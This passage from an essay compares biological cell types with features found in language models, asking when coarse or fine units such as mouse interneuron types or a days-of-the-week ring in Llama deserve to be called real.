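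Coarse units agree too easily for agreement alone to show that they are real. Randomly chosen genes can distinguish neurons from other brain cells, and the subspace that contains all possible activations recurs perfectly but is useless. A coarse unit therefore needs independent support as much as a fine one does. The cortical families have this support, and the ring that represents days of the week in Llama has some, because moving an activation along it changes the model's predictions smoothly. The large subspace of unstable latents in GPT-2 has much less. Some fine units are well supported, including "Sst Chodl" and the bipolar cells of the retina. A broad category can also be wrong, as it was for the mouse interneurons labelled "Sncg".

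### Cells as objects and features as directions

Cell types are groups of cells, so the fact that individual cells are separate objects does not show that cell types are more real than features. Each cell has a membrane and would exist if nobody sequenced it, whereas researchers posit a direction in activation space to explain what they see. But membranes do not settle whether ivy cells and neurogliaform cells are one type or two, just as the existence of separate tokens does not settle which features a network has.

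A more important difference is that a neuron acquires its identity through a series of cell divisions and changes in gene activity, which can produce distinct types. Development also provides evidence that does not depend on clustering adult cells, such as where and when a neuron was born. Paul's team used such evidence. Because mice and primates share an ancestor, calling a mouse cluster and a primate cluster the same type can mean that both species inherited the type from that ancestor.

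Two separately trained networks have no shared ancestor. When a feature in Pythia matches one in Mamba, the closest biological comparison is convergent evolution, in which similar demands produce similar solutions. (Models fine-tuned from the same base model are an exception, and for them it makes sense to ask whether a feature was inherited.)

But a developmental history does not guarantee sharp types. Cells with similar origins can lie along a gradient, and some of the variation among inhibitory neurons may reflect what the animal did recently. Networks also have a history, and researchers can save a network's weights throughout training to see when a feature appears, whereas sequencing a neuron destroys it. They can also run the same input repeatedly with and without a feature and compare all the downstream effects.

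Cells and features do differ in that an animal's cells have only one correct family tree, because each cell descended from one particular series of divisions. That tree may not line up neatly with a tree of cell types. A network's activations have no comparable history that would require one correct list of directions. Interventions can show that a feature has an effect, but a different dictionary might describe the same effect equally well.
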